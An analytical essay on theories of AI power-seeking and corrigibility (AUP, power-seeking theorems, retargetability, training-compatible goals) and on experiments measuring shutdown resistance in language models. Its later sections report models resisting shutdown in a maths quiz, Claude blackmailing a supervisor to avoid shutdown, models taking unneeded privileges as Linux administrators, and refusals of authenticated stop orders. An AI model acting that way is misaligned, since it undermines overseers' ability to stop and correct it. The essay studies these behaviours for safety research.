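Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, one for a dark table and one for a light table, and the robot could get 10 under either while the table is bare. Staining the table dark leaves 10 under the first and 0 under the second. The change of 10, divided by the original total of 20, is 0.5. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.34, so in this one-step example the robot stains the table only if the main reward for doing so is higher than that. Sweeping the floor around the table would change neither value, so it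 would have no penalty.

AUP can work without the right reward because very different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine makes it harder to produce anything the machine could have made. An agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals can therefore often protect its ability to pursue the right one without knowing what it is.

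The 2019 experiments used five small grid worlds and auxiliary rewards drawn at random. Three of the worlds tested whether the agent would avoid pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off switch, and an ordinary reinforcement learner failed in all three. An AUP agent that could plan ahead got the best outcome in all five worlds. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the idea that different goals depend on the same things, at least in worlds this simple.

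In the off-switch test, an agent that has been shut down can't earn any auxiliary reward, so escaping shutdown increases the auxiliary reward it can earn. AUP therefore penalises increases as well as decreases. An agent penalised only for decreases disabled the switch.

The agent also had to look several steps ahead, and a version that didn't failed the test. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. An agent that looks one step ahead compares disabling the switch now with disabling it a step later, and calculates a penalty of 1 before scaling. If it compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would be about 250.

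*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tests AUP in a larger setting, the game SafeLife, which has many chances for side effects that develop over time. It replaces the random rewards with a single auxiliary reward learned from the agent's observations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. Its method raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. In a modified software engineering test, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned.

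### When sources disagree about the reward

An agent should also be less certain about its reward when the evidence conflicts. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. If one method inferred her preferences from what she says and another from what she does, at least one of them would be confidently wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities from the two methods, as one would for independent evidence under Bayes' rule, can give absurd results. Suppose the first method gives toast 90%, cake 0.01% and salad 9.99%, and the second gives the same figures with toast and cake swapped. If all three were equally likely beforehand, the combined probability of salad is about 98%, though each method gave it only about 10%.

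Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to become less certain when its sources of information about the reward conflict. They describe an assistant choosing among four flights for Alice: $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. If the assistant gave a dollar and an hour equal weight, it would book the $2 flight, which is neither the shortest nor the cheapest. Their approach keeps the assistant uncertain about how Alice trades price against time, so it has a reason to ask her before booking.

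Too much doubt would leave the agent with nothing to do, so when the two sources support the same behaviour, most of the rewards the agent still considers possible should support it too. But this makes the agent less likely to notice when both sources are wrong. The paper's main method looks for rewards that would produce behaviour between what the two sources support. In a toy environment, this method balanced the two aims well.

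The paper also adapts AUP to an agent that can learn more. The original method discourages entire plans that have a large effect. The adapted agent can start such a plan, but has a reason to stop before an individual action that would destroy an option. For example, it could sand the table and then wait for an answer before opening a tin.

### Caution and power-seeking

In the theorems on power-seeking, an agent's tendency to keep its options open is a warning sign, whereas AUP and the work on reward uncertainty use much the same tendency to make agents careful. Turner's dissertation covers both. Both views can be right, because a robot keeps its options open when it looks after two tins of stain and also when it hides from the engineer who has come to switch it off.

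An agent that preserves its own options can still take away other people's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that POWER and the Q-values in AUP both measure what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the robot jams the door that the family uses to enter their workshop, but has its own way in. The robot can still stain the table either colour, so the AUP penalty with those two auxiliary rewards is zero, even though the family can no longer stain it themselves. The 2026 paper instead lets the agent pursue its own objective only within a constraint based on harm to the recipient of care.

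It also matters whether those options include correcting the agent. Rob leaves Alice free to refuse because her answer is useful, and if the emails were a better source, he would have less reason to protect that freedom. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' version of AUP also penalises only decreases, which makes sense if the aim is to stop an agent from losing options. But in the 2019 grid worlds, this choice removed the penalty for escaping shutdown.

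*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes correction an explicit part of an assistance game. The human's message includes a shutdown instruction, and the robot can defer to it, block its own shutdown or shut itself down. The paper requires the human's preferences about shutdown to be independent of their preferences about other outcomes.

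Someone who sees the robot store both tins can't tell whether it is being careful on the family's behalf or protecting its own ability to act. The difference shows if the family decides to take the light tin away before the robot has learned which finish they want. A robot that keeps the tins for the family will hand over the light one, even though it calculates that the tin is worth 5 at even odds.

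## From optimal policies to trained systems

The robot with the two tins of stain and the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems all follow optimal policies. Developers train real AI systems by adjusting a neural network's settings a little at a time in response to feedback. This process rarely finds an optimal policy, so it isn't obvious that the theorems apply to trained systems.

### Ngo's objection

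The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised this problem with Turner in an exchange of online comments. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo thought this depended on where training starts. If an agent is already very intelligent and can plan far ahead but has no goals, training it on a random reward function would probably give it these instrumental goals. But if training starts with a randomly initialised network, training will probably get stuck early, and the network will never form anything like a goal.

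The candy game shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose an untrained agent takes the candy 99% of the time and otherwise waits, then picks the chocolate or the hug at random. After a fixed number of tries, it settles on whichever treat gave it the highest reward. If the treats' rewards are random and independent, an agent with 1,000 tries ends up waiting about 66% of the time, almost the same as the optimal far-sighted agent. With only 20 tries, it ends up waiting about 9% of the time, mainly because in most cases it never waited during those tries, so it never saw the rewards for waiting.

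Ngo also argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Under the optimal policy for human reproductive fitness, people would be born knowing a vast amount, which doesn't help predict what people do. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet that lists the right move for every situation, which is different from skill and resembles it only in very simple cases. He also argued that we can predict an imperfect system without knowing the optimum. He knew almost nothing about perfect play in the video game StarCraft, but he was sure that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, wouldn't take over the world.

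Turner defended the theorems as a simplified model, like a physicist's spherical cow, to which one can later add the real-world differences that matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications mislead, and compared this one to a spherical cow of infinite weight, which would swallow the hill instead of rolling down it.

Turner gave a better argument about shutdown. An agent can achieve most goals better if it avoids being shut down, and people can see this without being optimal planners, so a capable but imperfect agent probably can too. He contrasted this with a case where the inference from optimal agents to real ones fails. If some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, nearly every optimal agent would carry it out at once, but no real agent would know how. On this view, a result about optimal agents applies to real agents when the useful action is easy to find.

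That seems right for an agent that has goals and reasons about how to achieve them. But Ngo still objected that instrumental convergence concerns what a system does to achieve the goals it has learned, and these may be very different from the reward function. Perhaps it is easy to train networks to follow rules and very hard to train them to plan for outcomes. They could then do well on almost any reward function without developing instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this mattered, but he still doubted that the theorems made anyone reason worse.

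He later changed his mind, writing in a note added to the exchange that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He didn't withdraw any of the proofs, and he still thought the theorems were informative about a system that plans with an internal utility function, but not about optimal policies for a reward function. In May 2023 he also added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the 2019 post in which he had explained the theorems informally. He called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave such an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

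### What reward does during training

Turner had set out his new view a year earlier, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself. But training has never strengthened thoughts about pressing the button, so the robot has no particular reason to want to press it.

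Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He doesn't expect training to produce one by default. He argues that selecting agents with high rewards favours those that want reward, but favours just as strongly those that want anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets its reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training also favours a robot that likes red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care about other things.

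Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find an optimal policy. Turner points out that these proofs require the agent to explore far more than any real agent would. An agent that explored this much would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug if the drug were rewarding enough. A real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Reading the reward function may not be enough to predict a system's behaviour. Someone who read a robot's complete reward function in its manual still might not know whether the robot had learned to pursue tidy rooms, red objects or button presses.

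The essay still accepts instrumental goals and relies on one. Turner argues that a robot that cares about tidying would choose not to press the button, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about and less rubbish would get put away. He says the same reasoning holds for most goals a system might learn. His colleague Quintin Pope added that the robot would probably want to control the button, if only to protect its values, and called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. So the argument rules out inferring instrumental goals from a reward function, but they can still be inferred from a learned goal.

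People disagree about how widely the essay applies. In 2023 Turner limited it to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's choices directly without having it learn a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner has since conceded that language models differ from his robot, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins and so may well have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen. He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously. He counts hard-coding the expected answers to a programming task as exploiting a badly specified task, which a model can do without wanting reward for its own sake.

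### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) offers one repair to the theorems by removing the assumption that the agent is optimal. It covers any procedure that takes an input, such as a reward function, and produces each outcome with some probability. The procedure might be a planner, a rule of thumb or a whole training run.

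Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some swap turns every input that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. In the candy game, A is the candy and B contains the chocolate and the hug. Swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate is enough to retarget an optimal far-sighted agent from A to B.

Suppose there are n such swaps, where each produces inputs that the procedure allows and no two of the resulting inputs are the same. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit, at least n times as many inputs favour B as favour A. The proof counts swaps in the same way as the earlier proof for the candy game, where two swaps gave a ratio of two to one.

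This proof doesn't require the agent to choose well. It also applies to a *satisficer*, which picks at random among all the options that are good enough. The table shows the results for satisficers with different standards when the three treats have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, across all six possible orders.

| Lowest acceptable reward | Orders that make waiting more likely | Ties | Orders that make candy more likely | Average chance of waiting |
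|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The satisficer chooses only by how good each option is, so swapping the rewards of two treats swaps their chances of being picked. Across the six reward orders, it is therefore more likely to pick one of the two treats behind the wait state than the candy. An agent that always picks the *worst* treat has the same tendency, and waits in four of the six orders. These results don't support some people's hope that an AI system would be safer if it settled for a good enough result, because the tendency comes from the number of options, not from how hard the agent tries to get the best one.

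Other procedures, such as always taking the candy, are not retargetable. Turner notes that an agent that learns by imitation isn't retargetable through a utility function. If the humans it imitates all take the candy, it will too. Choosing *actions* at random also differs from choosing outcomes at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing random actions to turning a steering wheel at random, which won't take you to a randomly chosen destination.

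The trainee that starts out taking the candy 99% of the time shows how more tries can make a training process retargetable. With 20 tries, it is more likely to end up with candy whatever the rewards are, so swapping rewards can't redirect it. With 139 or more tries, if candy has the highest reward, swapping that reward with the chocolate's makes the trainee more likely to end up waiting than taking the candy.

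One has to be careful when combining these results. A commenter showed that "more likely for most inputs" can go round in a circle. Suppose a procedure has three possible inputs and gives three outcomes these probabilities:

| Input | Candy | Chocolate | Hug |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Candy is more likely than chocolate for two of the three inputs, chocolate is more likely than the hug for two, and the hug is more likely than candy for two, so no outcome is the favourite overall.

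### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their result to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has five moves (up, down, left, right and jump). If the agent picks the first move with the highest reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose one of the other four moves as lead it to go down.

Now suppose the agent will die unless it goes down first. If rewards depend on what happens later, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, and so to go down. The prediction for the first move reverses depending on whether someone can retarget the agent's moves or their results. Turner and Tadepalli find it less worrying when only the moves can be retargeted, but also less useful to developers.

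They then ask whether the agent will leave the first room within 1,000 moves. Far more game screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so an agent that could reach whichever screen had the highest reward would almost always leave. Real learning algorithms can't search that thoroughly. If the reward depends on which items the agent is carrying at the end, changing the items' values can't redirect DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, because it explores too poorly to leave the first room.

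A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if it stayed in the first room for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword would make it leave. The example is slightly odd because, by their own account, the agent could finish with both items, so a perfect learner would leave in either case if both had positive values. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that is much better at exploring, should be even more retargetable. These arguments come from a semi-formal analysis of existing algorithms, with no new training experiment.

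Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful training method has to work for many tasks. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning agents didn't yet pose this kind of danger, but only because the agents couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions. If so, the good behaviour of weak systems is poor evidence that strong ones will behave well.

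Retargetability answers Ngo's objection that trained systems aren't optimal. It also partly answers the objection about learned goals, because the theorem is about how training inputs affect behaviour and doesn't require the system to value its reward. But someone still has to show that swapping the rewards would redirect the trained system. For advanced systems, Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals. The result is also still a count of possible inputs, and doesn't show which ones developers will use.

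### Goals that fit the training

Developers train a system until it behaves well, which rules out many goals that a random choice would allow. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals that remain.

They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function that makes the agent's actions optimal in all the states it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for instance, researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end. Its behaviour was compatible with both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

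Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. Suppose a cleaning robot is in an unfamiliar house. Its learned goal gives a reward of 8 for shutting down, which it can collect only once, and 0.5 per step for being in the conservatory, where it can stay. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5, which is less than 8, so the robot shuts down. If the two rewards were swapped, staying would be worth 80 and shutting down 0.5, so the robot would stay on. The robot never visited either state during training, so both goals fit its training equally well.

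If the robot can keep returning to n places, there are n such swaps. For every training-compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n others avoid it, so the share of these goals that avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + 1), or 90% with nine places. A more far-sighted agent gives more weight to return visits, so more places count and the share rises.

The result needs several assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal.
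- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible ones, each with the same chance.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is far-sighted.
- From the new state, the agent can't get back to any state it visited during training.

The assumption about negative rewards matters because a robot has good reason to shut down if everything in its new surroundings gives a negative reward. Suppose shutting down gives a single reward of −1 and the conservatory gives −2 per step. The robot shuts down, because staying would give a total of −20. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down gives −2 and staying gives a total of −10, so the robot still shuts down.

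The proof also assumes that swapping rewards in unfamiliar states leaves the agent's training behaviour optimal. That is true if the agent couldn't have reached those states during training. But if it could have walked to the conservatory and never did, a goal that makes the conservatory worth 80 might not fit its training behaviour, because an agent with that goal should have gone there.

This repair directly addresses the objection that learned goals differ from reward functions and that training shapes them. But it assumes the agent pursues its learned goal optimally in the new house, which brings back some of the optimality that Turner and Tadepalli had removed. It also doesn't help if the network learned rules or habits instead of a goal.

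The most doubtful assumption is that the robot's attitude to the new house is drawn at random, as if training had taught it nothing about houses. A robot that learned to value clean kitchens would probably value a clean kitchen in the new house too. Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) borrows an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that shows how badly such counts can fail. The example is about networks that learn to add four-digit numbers, but the same reasoning applies to one-digit numbers. There are 100 pairs of digits and 19 possible sums. If a network has learned 50 of the pairs, there are about 10^64 ways to fill in the other 50 answers, and only one is entirely right. In practice networks do learn to add, although the count suggests that they almost never will. Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written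 two papers on them, both about power-seeking.

That criticism is too harsh on the theorems as mathematics, but it is fair when people use them to predict what training produces. The criticism doesn't show that trained systems will accept shutdown. A robot that correctly extends its goal of clean kitchens to a new house also has a reason to keep running there. Turner's memo mainly addressed a different worry, that language models would start scheming against people without anyone training them to pursue goals. When a commenter asked about training AI systems for a very long time to achieve outcomes in many environments, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, since it might well produce agents with broad goals.

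Ngo doesn't reject the conclusion either. His *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that highly capable systems with broad, misaligned goals will tend to seek power, and that training may reinforce those goals if the systems behave well only while they expect supervision. Krakovna and Kramar took their notion of a learned goal from him.

### From imperfect training to loss of control

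Some researchers think that imperfect training makes the danger worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously*, published in October 2025, starts from what it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model actually achieves the best possible score on its stated objective. The paper argues that this is almost never true, because of three kinds of error. Take a network that learns to recognise insects in photographs:

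- **Approximation error:** no network of that size can represent the perfect classifier.
- **Estimation error:** the training photographs differ from the real world. If they all show insects on leaves, the network may treat leaves as a sign of an insect.
- **Optimisation error:** training stops before it finds the best settings for the photographs it has.

The shortfall from a perfect score is the sum of the three errors, so the assumption holds only if all of them are zero. Even without these errors, a model's stated objective would only approximate what its developers want. The paper argues that, under strong enough optimisation, these gaps plausibly lead to the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation makes things worse. Capable agents would also acquire instrumental goals and resist correction, and people would eventually lose control of them. Since nobody can tell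 in advance how much optimisation is too much, the paper calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

The first step is correct but establishes little. Even a classifier that mislabels one photograph in a billion violates the assumption, so we can't tell from the violation alone whether the gap is large enough to matter.

The step to strong Goodhart is weaker because it depends on extreme errors being common enough compared with extreme values of the true goal. The paper's reason for expecting this is that errors can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. That makes heavy-tailed errors possible but isn't evidence that they occur. In Karwowski and colleagues' small environments, true reward rose and then fell in only about a fifth of cases.

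The step to instrumental goals also conflicts with the paper's earlier argument, because it cites the theorems about optimal policies after arguing that training doesn't produce such policies. Retargetability would be a better basis, because it doesn't require an optimum. The paper also argues that training favours settings that keep a system running, since these lead to higher scores. But this happens only if staying in operation affects the scores during training. If nobody ever tried to switch the robot off while it was earning rewards, training had no successful resistance to reinforce. Long tasks that an agent can fail by running out of money or computing time are more likely to teach it to protect those resources.

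If strong Goodhart, instrumental goals and the failure of human control each have a 50% chance, given the steps before, the chance of all three is one in eight. This is much less certain than the "predictable and irreversible loss of control" that the paper warns about, but it would still be an alarming risk.

The paper suggests stopping training early or restricting the size of models to leave a safety margin. But developers who can't locate the breaking point can't tell how large that margin has to be, so the argument supports caution without supporting any particular limit.

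### A reassuring reading of the same theorems

According to the theorems on power-seeking, optimal agents tend to keep their options open. A commenter on Turner's 2019 post pointed out that one could present this as good news, because people don't want AI systems to make irreversible changes and the theorems suggest that optimal agents tend to avoid them. The commenter thought that this framing would have reassured many readers, and that people shouldn't change their views much because of formal results that are so open to interpretation.

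Turner agreed that one shouldn't change one's views too much, but for different reasons. He also pointed out that agents keep their options open only temporarily, because every agent eventually uses them up.

The example of a robot crossing a room with a vase shows how this limits the reassuring reading. Suppose the robot can finish in any of four places, with the vase either broken or intact, which makes eight possible endings. If it breaks the vase now, only four remain, so a robot that doesn't yet need to break the vase keeps more options by leaving it alone. But the vase is broken in half of the eight endings. The commenter ofer pointed out that swapping "broken" and "intact" turns every goal that favours preserving the vase into one that favours breaking it. Turner replied that he had claimed only that most agents won't break it immediately.

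The two readings overlap for shutdown. If the robot can't turn itself back on, being switched off is irreversible, so a robot that avoids irreversible changes will avoid shutdown.

### What the theorems can settle

Theorems of this kind are good at refuting general claims. Turner and colleagues' results show that far-sighted optimal agents with a wide variety of goals have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if their designers gave them no survival instinct. Satisficers also tend to keep their options open, so this tendency isn't limited to agents that insist on the best possible result. Supporters of the theorems have had to give up a general claim too. Turner believed that optimal agents generally head for states with more POWER until Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the error.

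The theorems' prediction applies to a system only if its choices respond to outcomes and not just to actions, it can find the outcomes that require staying in operation, and changing its training inputs can redirect it towards them. Tarsney objects that results that assume a lot about goals or environments give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of both. That is a good reason not to treat the theorems as proof of Bostrom's thesis, but engineers can check some of the assumptions for a particular system.

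Turner proposed training agents in a simulated world, swapping the rewards assigned to different outcomes, and training again to see whether the agents' behaviour changes to match. In the video game Minecraft, for example, researchers could reward agents for ending up in different parts of the map. He expected weakly trained agents to wander near the starting point whatever the rewards were. Better-trained agents would quickly tame a horse and head for a region where travel is faster, because most places on the map are far away.

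These results don't give the probability that a real system will resist shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar's n/(n + 1) would be a probability only if training drew goals at random, which real training doesn't do. Thorstad concludes that the theorems do not establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. Even *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper that relies on both the original theorems and Krakovna and Kramar's result, says it is an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost. To estimate how often such systems resist, researchers have to test them in situations where someone tries to switch them off.

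## Experiments on language models with vague and precise instructions

Researchers can test whether a language model will let people switch it off by giving it a task, announcing a shutdown and watching what it does. They can then repeat the test with a clearer instruction. The clearer instruction gives the model more information about what its user wants, but it doesn't change the rewards used to train the model. An omission in a prompt resembles designer's ignorance, and also agent's ignorance if it leaves the model unsure what the user would prefer.

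### A shutdown in the middle of a maths quiz

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, of the AI safety group Palisade Research, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The model could run the command anyway and leave the list unfinished, or it could interfere with the script and carry on. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model answered later problems.

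*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports results for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. They resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when the prompt didn't tell them to accept it. When the user's prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt made it clear that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its current task. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

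Thorstad doesn't find the first set of figures surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Grok 4's later results are more informative. Telling it to accept an interruption should have removed the most obvious ambiguity, yet resistance fell by only five percentage points. Nearly all the drop in resistance came from telling it which instruction mattered most.

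### Self-preservation or an unclear order?

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models resisted because their instructions were ambiguous. They built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure. The model failed to comply if it did anything except immediately ask for the next problem. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the model learned about the shutdown | Runs in which it complied |
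|---|---|
| Only the warning during the quiz | 7% |
| An earlier instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority, and asking for the next problem is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Only a request to shut down after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

The model's written reasoning also suggested confusion about the task. In a third of the runs where it did not comply with the basic version, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The clarified wording also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

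BlueDot, an organisation that trains people in AI safety, published a replication using Palisade's code and o4-mini. The original prompt already told the model to allow a shutdown even if it hadn't completed the task, but the model still resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger experiment. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100 runs. This sample is too small to rule out occasional resistance, because a model that resists 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of never resisting in 100 runs. DeepMind's 1,000 runs are stronger evidence, because a model that resists even 0.3% of the time has only about a 5% chance of never resisting in that many runs.

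One of Thorstad's objections to drawing broad conclusions from Palisade's work is that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. These results complicate that objection, because o4-mini also resisted fairly often despite an explicit instruction not to, at least when that instruction was in the system prompt, the text that a developer supplies before the user's message.

The two research groups disagree less than their headlines suggest. A member of the Palisade team replied that the team had never claimed to find a general survival drive, and that it also attributed the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks. But he or she added that giving shutdown top priority hadn't eliminated resistance in every model the team tested.

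The remaining dispute is about what to call resistance to shutdown that serves a task. A commenter on DeepMind's analysis argued that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this resistance, because staying in operation helps with so many tasks. On this view, a clear order can override the model's reason for staying on without removing that reason. A DeepMind researcher answered that a goal a model takes from its prompt is much less worrying than one it carries between conversations, because people can add a constraint to the prompt and give it priority.

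The commenter is right about the concept, since Omohundro's chess robot needs no goal of survival beyond its goal of playing chess. The last row of the table fits his account and DeepMind's equally well, because staying on doesn't help a model with the quiz once it has handed in its answers. The result is good evidence against survival as a terminal goal in this setting, but not against survival as an instrumental one. DeepMind's answer is about how easily people can control the behaviour, which depends on their remembering to write the constraint.

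Other experiments are harder to explain by an unfinished task. In one by Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a later variation, the researchers gave models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still attempted blackmail. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up.

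Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve *other* models. Switching off another model need not interrupt a model's own task, so this behavior is hard to explain by a drive to complete tasks or a wish to survive. The researchers raise the possibility that the models reproduce patterns from human writing about protecting others. If so, a system could resist shutdown without ever having worked out that staying on was useful.

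Such experiments need good controls to help separate these competing explanations. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs. Summerfield and colleagues recommend using proper control conditions and drawing fewer conclusions from anecdotes. DeepMind's version with the shutdown after the quiz is a control of this kind.

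They also describe refusal to shut down as a proxy for power-seeking, and link power-seeking to Turner and colleagues' theorems. They say gathering power is the best way to satisfy any objective because it maximises return averaged over all possible reward functions. This claim is stronger than what the theorems prove. In the earlier example, trade school gave the student more POWER, but college was the better choice for most reward functions.

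### Preferring to finish and stopping when asked

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley is closer to the quiz than the theorems about most reward functions are. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make a press more likely. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects afterward.

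One of the theorem's assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad questions how much the theorem shows about obedience, using his dog as an example. The dog would prefer to eat something it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked. Its general preference for eating is compatible with a preference for dropping the thing once its owner has asked.

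Similarly, a model may do better at its quiz by staying on but still stop when told to. If training has made the model follow instructions, a clear order can work like the penalty that kept the cleaning robot from disabling its switch. Grok 4's fall from 67% to 2% suggests that the assumption about interference in Thornley's theorem fails for this model when the order is clear enough, so the fall doesn't refute the theorem.

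The quiz gives even less evidence about how many reward functions favour staying on, because every model had the same kind of task. To test that claim, researchers would have to vary the tasks and the benefit of staying on while keeping the shutdown wording the same. The quiz does show that some models can discover that a shutdown would stop them from finishing and find a way round it. Real agents must have this ability if conclusions about optimal agents are to apply to them.

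Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that they would do so when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. In Palisade's experiment, finishing the quiz would have caused no harm, so a model that ignored a shutdown order there might still obey one when lives are at stake. The experiment doesn't test whether it would.

### Unneeded power in an administrator's job

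The quiz creates a conflict between a task and a shutdown. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking during more ordinary work. They made seven models administrators of a Linux computer in an isolated test environment and gave them ten tasks in a row. A model could complete each task with limited permissions, but it also had opportunities to take more. For example, when asked to create a read-only account for an auditor, it could also give itself unrestricted access.

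The study defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. Another AI model judged transcripts from 2,800 tasks and flagged 51, or 1.82%. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, which left 40 cases, or about 1.4%. The reviewers also checked a sample of the harmless verdicts, agreed with all of them, and assumed that the rest were correct.

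| Behaviour | Average score from the AI judge |
|---|---|
| Modifying the environment | 2.38% |
| Acquiring resources | 0.87% |
| Self-preservation | 0.34% |
| Increasing autonomy | 0.27% |
| Concealment | 0.25% |

These are average scores for separate behaviours, so they don't add up to the overall rate. Self-preservation, the most discussed instrumental goal, was much rarer than unnecessary changes to the computer.

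As a positive control, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. Missed cases of blatant power-seeking are therefore unlikely to explain the low rate in other runs, though the control doesn't show how well the judge detects subtle cases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced more than half of the 40 confirmed cases in the main experiment. It could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started on them without instructions, guessing what they involved. Azarm and colleagues think some of its behaviour was confusion or hallucination. A system that exceeds its authority by mistake can still do damage, but the mistake isn't evidence that the system seeks power as a means to its goals.

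The study also varied the pressure on the models. Some prompts threatened termination if fewer than 70% of the tests passed, and some warned that people would review the work for shortcuts. The judge flagged 2.00% of tasks with neither message, 1.00% with only the threat, and 2.14% with only the warning or with both. The drop from 2.00% to 1.00% is a difference between 14 tasks and 7, which could be chance. Under the threat, Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to fix earlier failures so that its pass rate would exceed 70%. It said openly that it was doing this to avoid termination, which is a kind of self-preservation but also the effect an employer would want such a threat to have.

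A separate test of obedience gave much less reassuring results. During a task, the researchers sent the model a security alert with an order to stop and an authentication code from its original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals as resistance to goal modification and left them out of the 1.82% power-seeking rate, although refusing an authorised order to stop is close to what many people fear from power-seeking systems.

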